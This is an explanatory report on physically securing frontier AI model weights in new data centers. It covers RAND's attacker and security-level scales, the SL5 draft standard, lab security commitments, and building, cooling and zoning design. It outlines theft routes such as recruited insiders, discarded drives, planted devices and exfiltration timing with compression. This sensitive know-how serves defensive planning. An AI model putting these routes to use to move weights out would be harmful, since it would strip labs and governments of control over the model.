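# Physical security for frontier model weights in regional data center buildouts

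## How weights can be stolen through a building

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. They are stored as ordinary files that can be copied. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Its weights take up terabytes of storage, and it runs on large numbers of specialized chips, called accelerators, inside a data center. A thief who wants the model has to send the files out over a network or carry them out of the building on a storage device.

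Companies are building AI data centers quickly. States and regions compete to host them with tax exemptions, cheap land and quick permits, and companies tend to build wherever they can get power soonest. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on input from 21 security experts. It concludes that these data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that security features cost less to include in the design than to add later.

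There is good evidence that foreign competitors want the capabilities of American models. In a joint advisory issued in September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of running "distillation campaigns" that have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from US models since late 2024, probably with their government's awareness. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It works through the same interface that paying customers use, so physical security cannot prevent it. One reason to steal weights instead is that distillation produces only an imitation, usually a weaker one, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes in passing, while the weights are the model itself. The advisory is evidence only of motive, not of attempts to carry weights out of a building.

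### What a copy is worth

A company that sells access to a model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but only while the model runs on machines the company controls. It can't do any of this with a stolen copy, and it can't recall the copy. Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the company trains the model to decline certain requests. But a thief can train that behavior away, as Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, pointed out in a talk on protecting data centers.

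The thief also avoids most of the cost of developing the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organization RAND, gives this as one reason to focus on weights. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Those models are long out of date, but the figures show how much more it costs to train a model than to run it. Besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Running a frontier model takes a good deal of expensive hardware that not every thief can afford, but a state has that hardware or can get it.

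### Where the copies sit

While a model is running, its weights are spread across the memory of many accelerators, where they have to be readable. Encryption can protect weights on a disk or a cable, but ordinary encryption doesn't protect them while they are in use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for stopping the most capable state attackers, calls for tamper protection around the chips' computing cores and memory because sensitive data must exist unencrypted during computation.

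The accelerators load the weights from storage servers, which hold the files permanently. A site that trains models also accumulates checkpoints, which are snapshots the software saves at intervals so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. A checkpoint from late in training is almost the finished model. There are also backups, sometimes in another room or building.

Security people often worry most about copies that nobody has recorded. RAND describes leftover training files and "temporary" copies that a researcher made and forgot, and Thiergart said in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. Outside AI, a thief stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept personal records of 17.5 million veterans and service members, and several companies have thrown out hard drives without destroying the data on them. A site assessment should therefore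 establish early how many copies the site will hold and who keeps count of them, because securing the main storage servers does little to protect a checkpoint stored elsewhere in the building.

### Who controls what

IAPS says that weaknesses are among the most urgent to fix when several vendors and providers share responsibility for defending against them. A buildout, the rapid construction of large AI data centers in a region, creates many of these weaknesses because so many parties are involved in each site. Responsibilities are usually divided roughly as follows ("developer" here means the property developer, not the company that trained the model).

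| Party | What it usually controls |
|---|---|
| Developer | Choice of site, layout, structure, schedule, choice of builders |
| Landlord | The land and building after completion, the lease, who else may rent space |
| Operator | Power, cooling, doors, cameras, guards and visitor lists from day to day |
| Cloud company | Servers, storage and internal network, and the technicians who replace parts |
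| AI lab | The weights, the software that uses them, often the encryption keys, and which models run at the site |
| Contractors | Wiring, installation, repair, cleaning and guarding, and the hiring of people who do these jobs |
| Local and state government | Zoning, building permits and inspections (mostly local); tax exemptions and other subsidies (mostly state) |

One large company may fill most of these roles, or five companies may divide them. If they are divided, the AI lab, which has the most to lose, may have little say over the building. It may sign a lease after the developer has settled the design of the walls, loading dock and visitor route. The lab can write security terms into the lease, but another company employs the staff who control entry.

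IAPS argues that private firms will also underinvest in security because they do not bear all the harm from a breach, some of which falls on national security and on competitors. This applies to the lab, and more strongly to a landlord whose income depends on filling space. The governments in the last row control none of the machines, but they can influence a project early because permits and subsidies come before most of the construction.

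### From the building to the weights

RAND lists 38 routes an attacker might use to steal weights, the great majority of which have precedents in real attacks on other targets. Many require no physical presence. A building adds some routes and makes others easier.

The most direct way to steal weights is to carry out a device that holds data. Failed drives have to be disposed of after technicians replace them, and RAND names waste disposal as a common, low-risk opening for an attacker. An attacker may need only a plausible job to get into the server room. RAND notes that the job need not involve computers, since cleaners and maintenance crews also go where the servers are. Attackers use force less often. At one Chicago data facility, intruders incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment in the fourth break-in there in two years.

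Thieves have also targeted AI hardware on the road. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an NBC News investigation that found over $100 million in losses since June 2026. For two of the lost loads, other drivers had deliberately rammed the escort vehicles. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the industry's problem at $150 million. These thieves want hardware to resell and have no obvious use for a model, and new servers on a truck hold no weights anyway. But the cases show that organized groups already study the movements of data center equipment and are willing to use violence. An intelligence service could hire such groups.

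An intruder can also plant a recording device or tamper with equipment already in the building. Encryption alone is not enough protection, because compromised equipment can record the key when an authorized person logs in. Attackers posing as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London installed recording devices on its computers in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Attackers can also tamper with equipment at a supplier before delivery, without entering the building.

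Working electronics emit radio waves and sound, and their power draw varies slightly. Someone nearby can sometimes use these signals to reconstruct the data inside. RAND reports that many experts think it infeasible to steal a whole set of weights this way, because the weights are so large and the leak is so slow. An encryption key is tiny by comparison, and an attacker who has the key can read a stolen encrypted drive. The risk to a site is hard to judge, because RAND's interviewees differed widely on such attacks and, as IAPS notes, secret chip designs make independent testing difficult. The threat seems serious from a top intelligence service but minor from almost anyone else.

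Finally, a thief can recruit someone who already has a badge. According to RAND, the recruiter can pretend to be anyone and choose a story to suit the target, such as posing as a campaigner for openness or a company that pays people to try out its product. A loyal employee who would report an offer from a foreign agent may therefore not report this one, and may never learn who benefited. RAND's experts disagreed about a great deal, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

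Public data are only a limited guide to how often these attacks happen. By RAND's count, almost 12% of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches involved some physical element, so physical attacks are not rare. But that count covers breaches of every kind, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

### Theft and sabotage

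A foreign state might prefer to break a model rather than copy it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a national security program, lists theft, malicious modification and sabotage as separate threats. Thiergart expects sabotage to become more important as AI takes over more of AI research, because a rival country with equally good models has less reason to steal and more reason to disrupt, and a delay of weeks at the wrong moment could decide a close race. Corrupted training data or slightly faulty hardware could waste months before anyone noticed.

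Theft and sabotage require different defenses. A thief has to get in and then get a large amount of data out, so the defender has two chances to stop the theft, and much of the effort goes into monitoring what leaves. A saboteur doesn't need to take anything out and may be able to damage power or cooling without entering the server room, so the defender also has to protect equipment that a designer concerned only with theft might leave behind an ordinary fence.

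Preventing theft and preventing sabotage conflict on one point. Spare copies of the weights in several places protect against sabotage, but each is one more thing to steal. Thiergart and colleagues let the site's owner decide which threats to guard against. They base their building requirements on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most sensitive classified information, and say that the applicable parts depend on whether the owner is guarding against only the theft of weights and keys or against sabotage as well. A developer's promise of a "secure" building is therefore vague unless it specifies which of these threats the building is meant to withstand.

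### Why size matters

Size is the defender's main advantage against theft. Nobody can memorize a frontier model or read it out over the phone. Take a model of one trillion parameters (individual weights) at two bytes each, which makes 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time to send it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the line:

- At 1 gigabit per second: 16 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.
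- At 1 megabit per second: 16 trillion ÷ 1 million = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

A thief inside the network could finish overnight on the faster line but would need half a year on the slower one, giving the defender that long to notice. One of the main proposals of Thiergart and colleagues is therefore a physical cap on how fast data can leave Weight Enclaves, their name for the isolated systems that handle weights. A hardware cap holds even if the attacker controls all the software behind it.

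RAND recorded a heated debate among its experts about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Whether a limit is practical depends largely on what the site is for. One megabit per second carries about 125,000 characters of plain text each second, which may be ample for a research cluster but is far too little for a site that serves millions of customers.

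Compression weakens the cap further. Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief could shrink weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, and even at the lower figure the 185 days become about 12. Their experiments used much smaller models than frontier ones, so the figure for frontier models may differ, but a defender would be unwise to base the cap on the uncompressed file size. Brown and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no physical access and so cannot plug in a drive.

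That assumption is important here because 2 terabytes fits on a portable drive the size of a bar of soap. Good portable drives can write a gigabyte per second, so the copy takes a little over half an hour. Limits on the outside network connection don't slow it. Better network defenses make a drive more attractive to a thief, so security depends more on who may enter the room, what they may bring, and whether anyone checks them on the way out.

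Under the draft standard, any transfer too large for the capped line has to travel on encrypted physical media, so at a well-defended site people would carry drives full of weights past the guards as part of their job. The guards would have to distinguish authorized drives from others, and the encryption keys would need at least as much protection as the drives. For its highest security level, RAND recommends supervising everyone who enters and limiting data transfers so strictly that even approved staff could not take large amounts of data out of the room.

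## The five security levels and the one a site needs

A site that keeps out burglars may not stop an intelligence service, so anyone judging a site has to decide which attackers it should withstand. People who work on this problem often use two scales from RAND's 2024 report. One ranks attackers by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), meaning the skill, money, people and existing access they have for an operation. The other ranks systems by security level (SL1 to SL5), according to the most capable attacker they can probably stop. The numbers match, so an SL3 system should stop OC3 attackers and anyone weaker.

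### How RAND made the scales

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, according to their methodology chapter (their conclusion gives 31). Fourteen came from frontier AI companies, including eight senior security staff. Six were government specialists in national security, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two studied insider threats.

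The list of 38 attack routes came from the interviews and published records. The researchers included a route if they found a real case of it, if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public. The experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 on how feasible it was for each class of attacker. Each score covers a 20-percentage-point range for the chance that a single operation succeeds, from at most 20% for a 1 to more than 80% for a 5. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain.

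Bribing or persuading an employee, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Training an agent to apply for a sensitive job scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4, and 5 for OC5. The 5 means the experts thought a top state operation would usually get its own agent hired at an ordinary company.

RAND used these scores to help decide which level each defense belongs to. A defense generally starts at the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 on the attack it prevents. Defenses against bribery therefore start at SL3, and those against planted job candidates start at SL4. RAND then revised the results in further rounds with the experts.

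The scores are rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average. Even a score of 1 can mean a high risk over repeated attempts, and a site that holds a famous model may well attract more than one. If five independent operations each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

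### The five classes of attacker

| Class | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure | Crime syndicates, industrial spies |
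| OC3 (insider) | One employee with fewer resources | Small | Real access to sensitive systems | Disgruntled staff |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | State help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations a top state cares about most |

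The budgets are upper limits. They rise a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, but only tenfold from OC3 to OC4. The main difference between a large criminal group and a state is therefore their powers and skills rather than money. A state can arrest people, give its agents legal cover and listen to telephone networks, and its teams include specialists in physical operations and recruiting spies.

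RAND's definitions offer weaker assurance at the higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop. An SL4 system can likely thwart "most" standard operations by leading agencies, but some would presumably succeed, since the top states can each run more than 100 a year. For SL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim the system stops most top-priority operations.

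RAND's scale does not cover insiders until SL3, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. This is a serious gap for a new data center, where hundreds of contractors may have had badges.

The scales also assume that a state attacker is foreign and works in secret. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against organizations there. This matters when companies choose where to build, because IAPS expects power shortages and slow permits to push many AI data centers outside the West.

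### What each level asks of a building

Each level includes everything below it. The table gives the measures that matter most to a physical site.

| Level | Entry and guards | Devices and inspections | Where the weights sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An ordinary guarded cloud data center | No special rule | Mostly with a standard cloud company |
| SL2 | Authorized people only; a log of visitors | No special rule | On servers, never on laptops |
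| SL3 | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space to the machines | Searches for intruders about every hour and for unauthorized devices about every month | On machines that no other organization uses |
| SL4 | Guards and electronic controls that stop even two people acting together from reaching the machines without further approval | No phones, laptops or drives in or near the room; unneeded ports removed or sealed | In a separate room, out of view of windows and away from thin shared walls |
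| SL5 | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works on the system alone | Inspections about every week for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables | On a fully isolated network or in special tamperproof devices |

Moving from SL1 to SL2 requires almost no change to the building, because RAND considers a standard cloud company's data center sufficient for both. A developer that advertises SL2 physical security is therefore describing normal industry practice.

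At SL3, RAND wants the lab itself or a high-end security firm to guard the machines, rather than the building's owner. At SL4, the lab needs at least a separate room for its hardware. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet the SL4 requirements, although a more specialized service might. At SL5, the site needs protection equal to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence, including the construction rules in ICD 705, but it does not need government accreditation.

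The limits on outgoing data also tighten. For SL4, RAND suggests a hardware cap of perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year, but calls for more research on the right figure. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 25,000 bits per second.

At SL5, up to 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by all routes combined, including drives and paper. With the sixteenfold compression that Brown and colleagues estimated, the model would shrink to 125 gigabytes, which a thief could remove in two and a half months without exceeding the limit. The protection comes mainly from a separate rule that several people must review and approve everything that leaves.

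RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it would still hold after all the others had failed. A fence, a lobby door and a server room door count as one layer if the same stolen badge opens all three.

A security level applies to the whole system that protects the weights, including software, staff and suppliers, so strictly speaking a building has no level of its own. An assessor can judge only whether a building would let its occupants reach a given level. RAND stresses that spending on defenses against one kind of attack does not make up for neglecting another. RAND did not write its lists as a certification standard, and the *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, is still a draft.

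### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more and others slightly less. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, armed guards and isolated rooms are unnecessary, and if the second is right, they are useless against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

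More interviews probably wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the best evidence is secret. Opinions varied widely on physical intrusion, suppliers and the recruitment of insiders, the areas that matter most for a building, but little on ordinary hacking.

SL4 measures can be worth paying for even if, as the pessimists argue, nothing stops OC5. Leading states can run OC4 operations against many targets every year but only a handful of OC5 operations. To steal from a site that can stop an OC4 team, a state would have to use one of those few OC5 operations, and most sites would not be a high enough priority.

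The optimists' argument is harder to answer from public evidence. RAND replies that most top-level operations stay secret. That is a good reason not to take comfort in an absence of known attacks, but it doesn't show that any particular SL4 measure works. The experts disagreed about which measures contribute most to security, and the ones that would slow a lab's research were the most controversial.

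They also disagreed over whether the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, which some called unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise at SL3 allows 20 people to make copies, 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 100 to use them through a connection that limits output.

### Whether anyone can reach SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND did not think standard products and practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It called for new hardware that could run a model without ever releasing its weights, and expected labs to need help from national security agencies.

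RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic about SL5 sites that only run finished models (inference). It concludes that builders could make one today with proven technology. The site would have few outside connections, software that rarely changes and tight limits on who may enter. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but concedes that these restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

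The two judgments are compatible because the 2026 design avoids most of the difficulty by giving up things that a commercial site needs. It is also still a design, and RAND's next step is detailed engineering and prototypes. A developer can reasonably cite it as evidence that SL5 is possible for a small, specialized facility, but not as evidence that a large regional site serving the public could reach SL5 today.

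### The SL5 draft standard

RAND listed what SL5 would require but left much of it to be developed. Thiergart and colleagues are trying to turn the list into requirements that a builder can follow. They published version 0.1 of their draft in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded a year earlier that includes engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data center companies. Contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, although contributing does not imply endorsement, according to the draft.

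The draft assumes RAND's OC5 attacker, equivalent to about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is written primarily for a lab close to fully automating AI research. A model that can do this is valuable mainly for the research it does inside the lab, and a rival state would have a strong reason to steal it or disrupt the work. The lab decides which models are capable enough to need SL5, and the draft calls these "covered models".

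The task force wants SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029. It wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but doesn't expect them to operate at that level from now on. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the effort, gives the switching time as three to six months. The first version of the standard therefore covers only things that take years, such as constructing buildings, developing secure chips and setting up a vetting program. Labs can postpone some expensive daily routines until they need them.

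The draft still lacks most of the ordinary controls that a high-security site would need. It also lists several open questions, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help and whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with.

A third open question is whether even several encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link from one of the most capable states. If they can't, large transfers would have to travel on physical media, and a lab might be unable to train one model across several sites. That would favor a single very large site over several smaller ones. For now, a claim that a building is "SL5-ready" can mean only that its designers followed an early draft.

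The hosting institute thinks it likely that labs will automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless they change course.

### What labs have promised and what they have reached

A site's physical security is usually only as strong as the lab renting it requires, so the lab's policy is a sensible place to look for a target. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says that the company adds security safeguards when a model crosses certain capability thresholds. The details matter more than this principle, and Anthropic has changed them several times.

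Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), which is easy to confuse with RAND's. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, but in May 2025 Anthropic amended its ASL-3 Security Standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Before that, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The 2025 standard therefore did not cover one of the most likely physical attacks, in which a foreign service recruits a technician to copy a drive.

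Anthropic has also changed how firm its promise is. It originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organization, explains why the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down to add safeguards while competitors did not, it would fall behind and less responsible companies could take the lead. The same reasoning applies to physical security, because hardening a building takes time. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review.

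OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published their own frameworks, and labs revise them often. Someone assessing a site should ask the prospective tenant for the current version rather than rely on a reference to "industry-leading security". They should check which attackers the framework names, which insiders it leaves out, which models it covers, and whether the lab must meet the requirements before it moves a model to the site.

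The best recent evidence of what labs have achieved is secondhand. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a December 2026 Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below SL3. Unnamed sources and an unpublished review are weak evidence for an exact rating, and the two accounts differ on whether the companies have reached SL3. Neither suggests that either company has reached SL4, the first level designed to stop attacks by states.

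A stronger building at a regional site will not protect a model by itself, because a sensible thief will go to the lab's headquarters if the same weights sit on a less secure system there. But the lab may fix its software and staff procedures within a year or two, and the building will be in use long after that, so it makes sense to design a new building for a higher security level than the lab moving into it has reached.

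### Choosing a level for a site

RAND's scales do not specify how much security a model should have. At present, the lab mostly decides this, within the limits of the building it can get. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the federal government should treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Whoever decides has to consider what will run at the site, how capable the models will be and how long a stolen copy would stay valuable.

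If a site will run only models whose weights anyone can download, it gains nothing from guarding its copies. It still needs ordinary security for its customers' data.

A site that trains models or supports research may also hold unreleased models, checkpoints, and the methods that produced them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal such methods and notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. A cap on outgoing data does not prevent this, so the site needs stricter limits on who can see or overhear the work.

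Although no research happens at an inference site, it needs the complete weights to run the model, so a thief can steal the same files there as at a training site. There may be many more inference sites, each with its own copy. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* observes that inference and continuing research appear to account for a growing share of spending on computing, which was once mostly for training. Inference sites do have one advantage when they run only released models, because those are older than the models still in the lab.

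The more capable a model is, the more harm its theft could do. A model that can speed up AI research or help its user build a weapon needs more protection than one that mainly writes emails. The security level a site needs depends on the most capable model it will hold during its life, not the one it opens with. According to the draft standard, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, when some buildings now in design will have only just opened.

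A stolen copy also loses value over time. The best models with openly published weights trail the best closed ones by some months. Call that lag L, and let t be the number of months from the model's release to the theft. A thief who steals the model instead of waiting for an equally good open one gains roughly L − t months. If L is six, a theft on release day gains six months, and a theft four months later gains two. A theft three months before release gains nine, because t is then −3. The lag is uncertain and differs between tasks, but for any given lag an earlier theft gains more time, so unreleased models deserve the most protection.

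A rival that has already made a fair imitation of a model through distillation gains even less from stealing the original. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the Chinese distillation campaigns targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

Expensive security seems a poor investment for a site that will only ever run older models, since the secret it protects will be worth little within a year. This argument is much weaker for a site that will receive each new frontier model. An OC5 operation can take years, so its planners are unlikely to be after one particular model, and a technician they recruit this year can copy whatever the site holds in 2028. A few months' lead may also be worth a great deal if the model can improve its successors. And if someone uses a stolen model to build a weapon, a later open release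 does not undo the damage.

These considerations support roughly the following choices, though a lab that knows its models well could reasonably choose differently. SL2 is probably enough for a closed model that open models have nearly matched. A site that serves a current frontier model to the public should meet SL3 from the day the weights arrive, because lower levels don't address insider threats, and its design should leave room for SL4. Sites that hold unreleased frontier models or do frontier research have good reason to aim for SL4 from the start. SL5 makes sense for models that could automate AI research, and for now it requires a restricted, specialized facility.

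The developer often doesn't yet know who the tenant will be. RAND generally advises organizations to get one level working well before they pay for the next, but it makes an exception for those that may need to move up several levels within a few years. It advises them to start early on the measures with the longest lead times. For a developer without a tenant, that means leaving space for separate rooms, extra checkpoints and a second guarded boundary, and waiting to hire armed guards until a lab signs a lease and says what it will bring.

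## Choosing the site and constructing the building

### How companies choose sites

Companies choose sites mainly for electricity. A large AI data center can need a gigawatt or more, and Brookings reports that a grid connection can take years in some parts of the US. Developers look for places with spare power, or put generators beside the data center to avoid waiting for the grid. They also consider land, taxes, the speed of permits, and the supply of equipment and skilled builders.

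Local opposition narrows the choice of sites. Some counties have moratoriums on new data centers, some state legislatures are considering statewide ones, and some governors want new taxes on the energy data centers use.

Inference sites work better near their users, because distance delays the answers, but a training site can go almost anywhere that has power. Since training sites often hold unreleased models, the sites with the most to protect are also the easiest to put in a secure location.

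Security is missing from this list of criteria. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) recommends involving security staff before a company buys land or signs a lease. They should consider the threats to the location, its present and future neighbors, the local law, and whether the site can meet physical standards without costly workarounds. The principles are voluntary, but following this one costs little, and a company can't change the location after it has built there.

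### How fast they build

Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, combines several ways of building quickly. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) explains that the site was an ordinary data center for web traffic two years earlier. Meta reworked it and connected conventional buildings, buildings designed for AI, and "rapid deployment structures" into one gigawatt-scale cluster. By October 2026 the cluster had hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and Meta had used its first phase to train frontier models.

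The rapid deployment structures are large weatherproof tents. According to Michael Thomas, whose company Cleanview tracks data center construction, six tents of 125,000 square feet each went up in about two months, whereas the first five conventional buildings on the campus took two to three years (Shopifreaks, *Meta is so starved for AI compute*, 2026). A nearby 200-megawatt gas plant powers the tents. *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* (Morales, 2026) gives a construction time of three months and describes tents at several sites. According to SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* (2025), the design uses prefabricated power and cooling modules and prioritizes speed over redundancy.

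Other projects are larger. Meta's Hyperion, a new campus in rural Louisiana, had grown to 5 gigawatts and more than $50 billion by July 2026 (Sweezy, 2026, *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Data Center Into A $50 Billion Megaproject*). The United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt complex in May 2025.

Some companies save time by reusing buildings. xAI put its first Memphis supercomputer in a former appliance factory in 2024, and some cryptocurrency miners are converting their sites because the sites already have large power connections. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor's newsletter, recommends buying an existing building as the first way to speed up a project. It also describes factory-made modules from Crusoe, which are each the size of a shipping container, use about a megawatt, and arrive with power, cooling and racks installed. Crusoe can deploy them in as little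 as three months, though a gigawatt site would need about a thousand.

Developers hurry because delays are expensive. If a $50 billion site loses its value evenly over five years, each month of delay costs roughly $830 million. A developer may therefore be willing to pay for stronger walls but not to delay the site's opening to build them.

Companies publish little about how they protect these sites, for good reason. Whether a building is a light shell or concrete doesn't by itself determine how secure it is, because security also depends on how strong the rooms inside are and how careful the guards are.

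### Layers and zones

Thiergart and colleagues provide the most detailed public description of a building meant for SL5. Most of their building rules are based on ICD 705, the US government directive for rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Its construction manual, the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, deals mainly with rooms where people read, discuss and store secrets. An AI hall contains few people and many megawatts of machinery, so some of the rules fit it poorly, and the draft standard acknowledges that AI data centers may need additional ones.

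The draft calls for several layers of security around the protected rooms, such as a fence, a building with controlled entry, and controlled areas inside it. They are mainly meant to detect intruders before they reach the weights. This is fairly easy on a large rural site if the developer buys enough land and doesn't put the building at the edge of the property. Inside the US, *ICS 705-1*, the official standard behind the manual, allows lighter walls and slower alarm response at sites with layered security.

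Within these layers, the draft divides the site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Red Zones are hardened and contain every machine with a network path to protected information. Black Zones can be in the same building but have no such path, so an intruder who gets into an office or an ordinary server room there finds no cable that leads to the weights.

Data centers often share power and cooling between halls, which complicates the division. Under the manual, utilities serving other areas should not pass through a SCIF without special approval. A cooling pipe that crosses one hall to reach the next would need a different route or extra protection. The draft does not specify how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share.

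The way companies connect their clusters is a bigger obstacle. Each Weight Enclave has to be in a single facility, and enclaves at different facilities must not have a direct network link. Any enclave traffic that leaves the Red Zone has to run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if it is encrypted. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network that links pairs of regions at 16 to 48 petabits per second. At 16 petabits per second, a 2-terabyte model would take a thousandth of a second to cross. A campus of neighboring buildings might count as one facility, since the draft has rules for connections between buildings, but a cluster spread over several regions could not. Improving the buildings would not be enough for such a cluster to comply, so its owner would have to change how it trains models.

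### Walls, ducts and power lines

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone have to form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. It prevents people from entering unnoticed, for example through the space above a false ceiling, and from seeing or hearing what happens inside.

The manual's standard wall is three layers of wallboard, each five-eighths of an inch thick, on metal or wooden studs, sealed from the true floor to the true ceiling. This wall is enough for a site with layered security. It would not delay a determined intruder for long, so the site depends on alarms and guards to stop anyone who breaks through. Without layered security, a room that keeps secrets outside safes also needs steel mesh or plywood in its walls. A concrete vault needs walls at least eight inches thick.

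Existing brick, concrete or cinderblock walls can count toward the standard, which makes an old factory a reasonable starting point. Fabric does not meet it, so a Red Zone in a tent would need a rigid room built inside. The ceiling has to meet the same standard as the walls, and a 125,000-square-foot space would need nearly three acres of it. Prefabricated units also need checking because, according to the manual, manufacturers' claims that they are built to SCIF standards may be inaccurate.

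Cooling requires openings in this barrier. The manual calls for steel bars or grilles across most ducts larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a sheet of letter paper, to keep people from crawling through. How much of a problem this is depends on the cooling method. Suppose a 10-megawatt hall gets rid of its heat by warming air or water by 10 degrees Celsius. The total opening it needs in one direction is the heat divided by the heat that each square meter of opening can carry away:

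- Outside air moving at 5 meters per second: 10,000 kilowatts ÷ (1.2 × 10 × 5) = about 167 square meters.
- Water moving at 2 meters per second: 10,000 kilowatts ÷ (4,200 × 10 × 2) = about 0.12 square meters.

Warming a cubic meter of air by one degree takes 1.2 kilojoules, compared with 4,200 for a cubic meter of water. Air cooling would need openings covering about two-thirds of a tennis court, while the pipes for liquid cooling would take up the area of two sheets of letter paper. Liquid cooling, which Prometheus and many other new AI sites use, therefore makes a sealed hall much more practical. Many cryptocurrency mines are sheds that draw outside air through open walls, and converting one to a Red Zone would mean replacing most of the building.

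Power lines create a conflict between preventing theft and preventing sabotage. Under the manual, electrical utilities should enter a SCIF at a single point, which leaves fewer openings to filter and inspect. The Security Industry Association recommends multiple independent utility feeds so that one failure does not shut down the site. A designer could give each feed its own protected entry, but would have to pay for the extra filters and justify departing from the manual.

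### Shielding against stray signals

TEMPEST is a set of standards and measures against spying on equipment through its stray signals. The draft requires shielding to stop radio waves from leaving a Red Zone and dedicated power conditioning to prevent anyone from inferring activity from the power line. It also bans wireless devices inside the zone.

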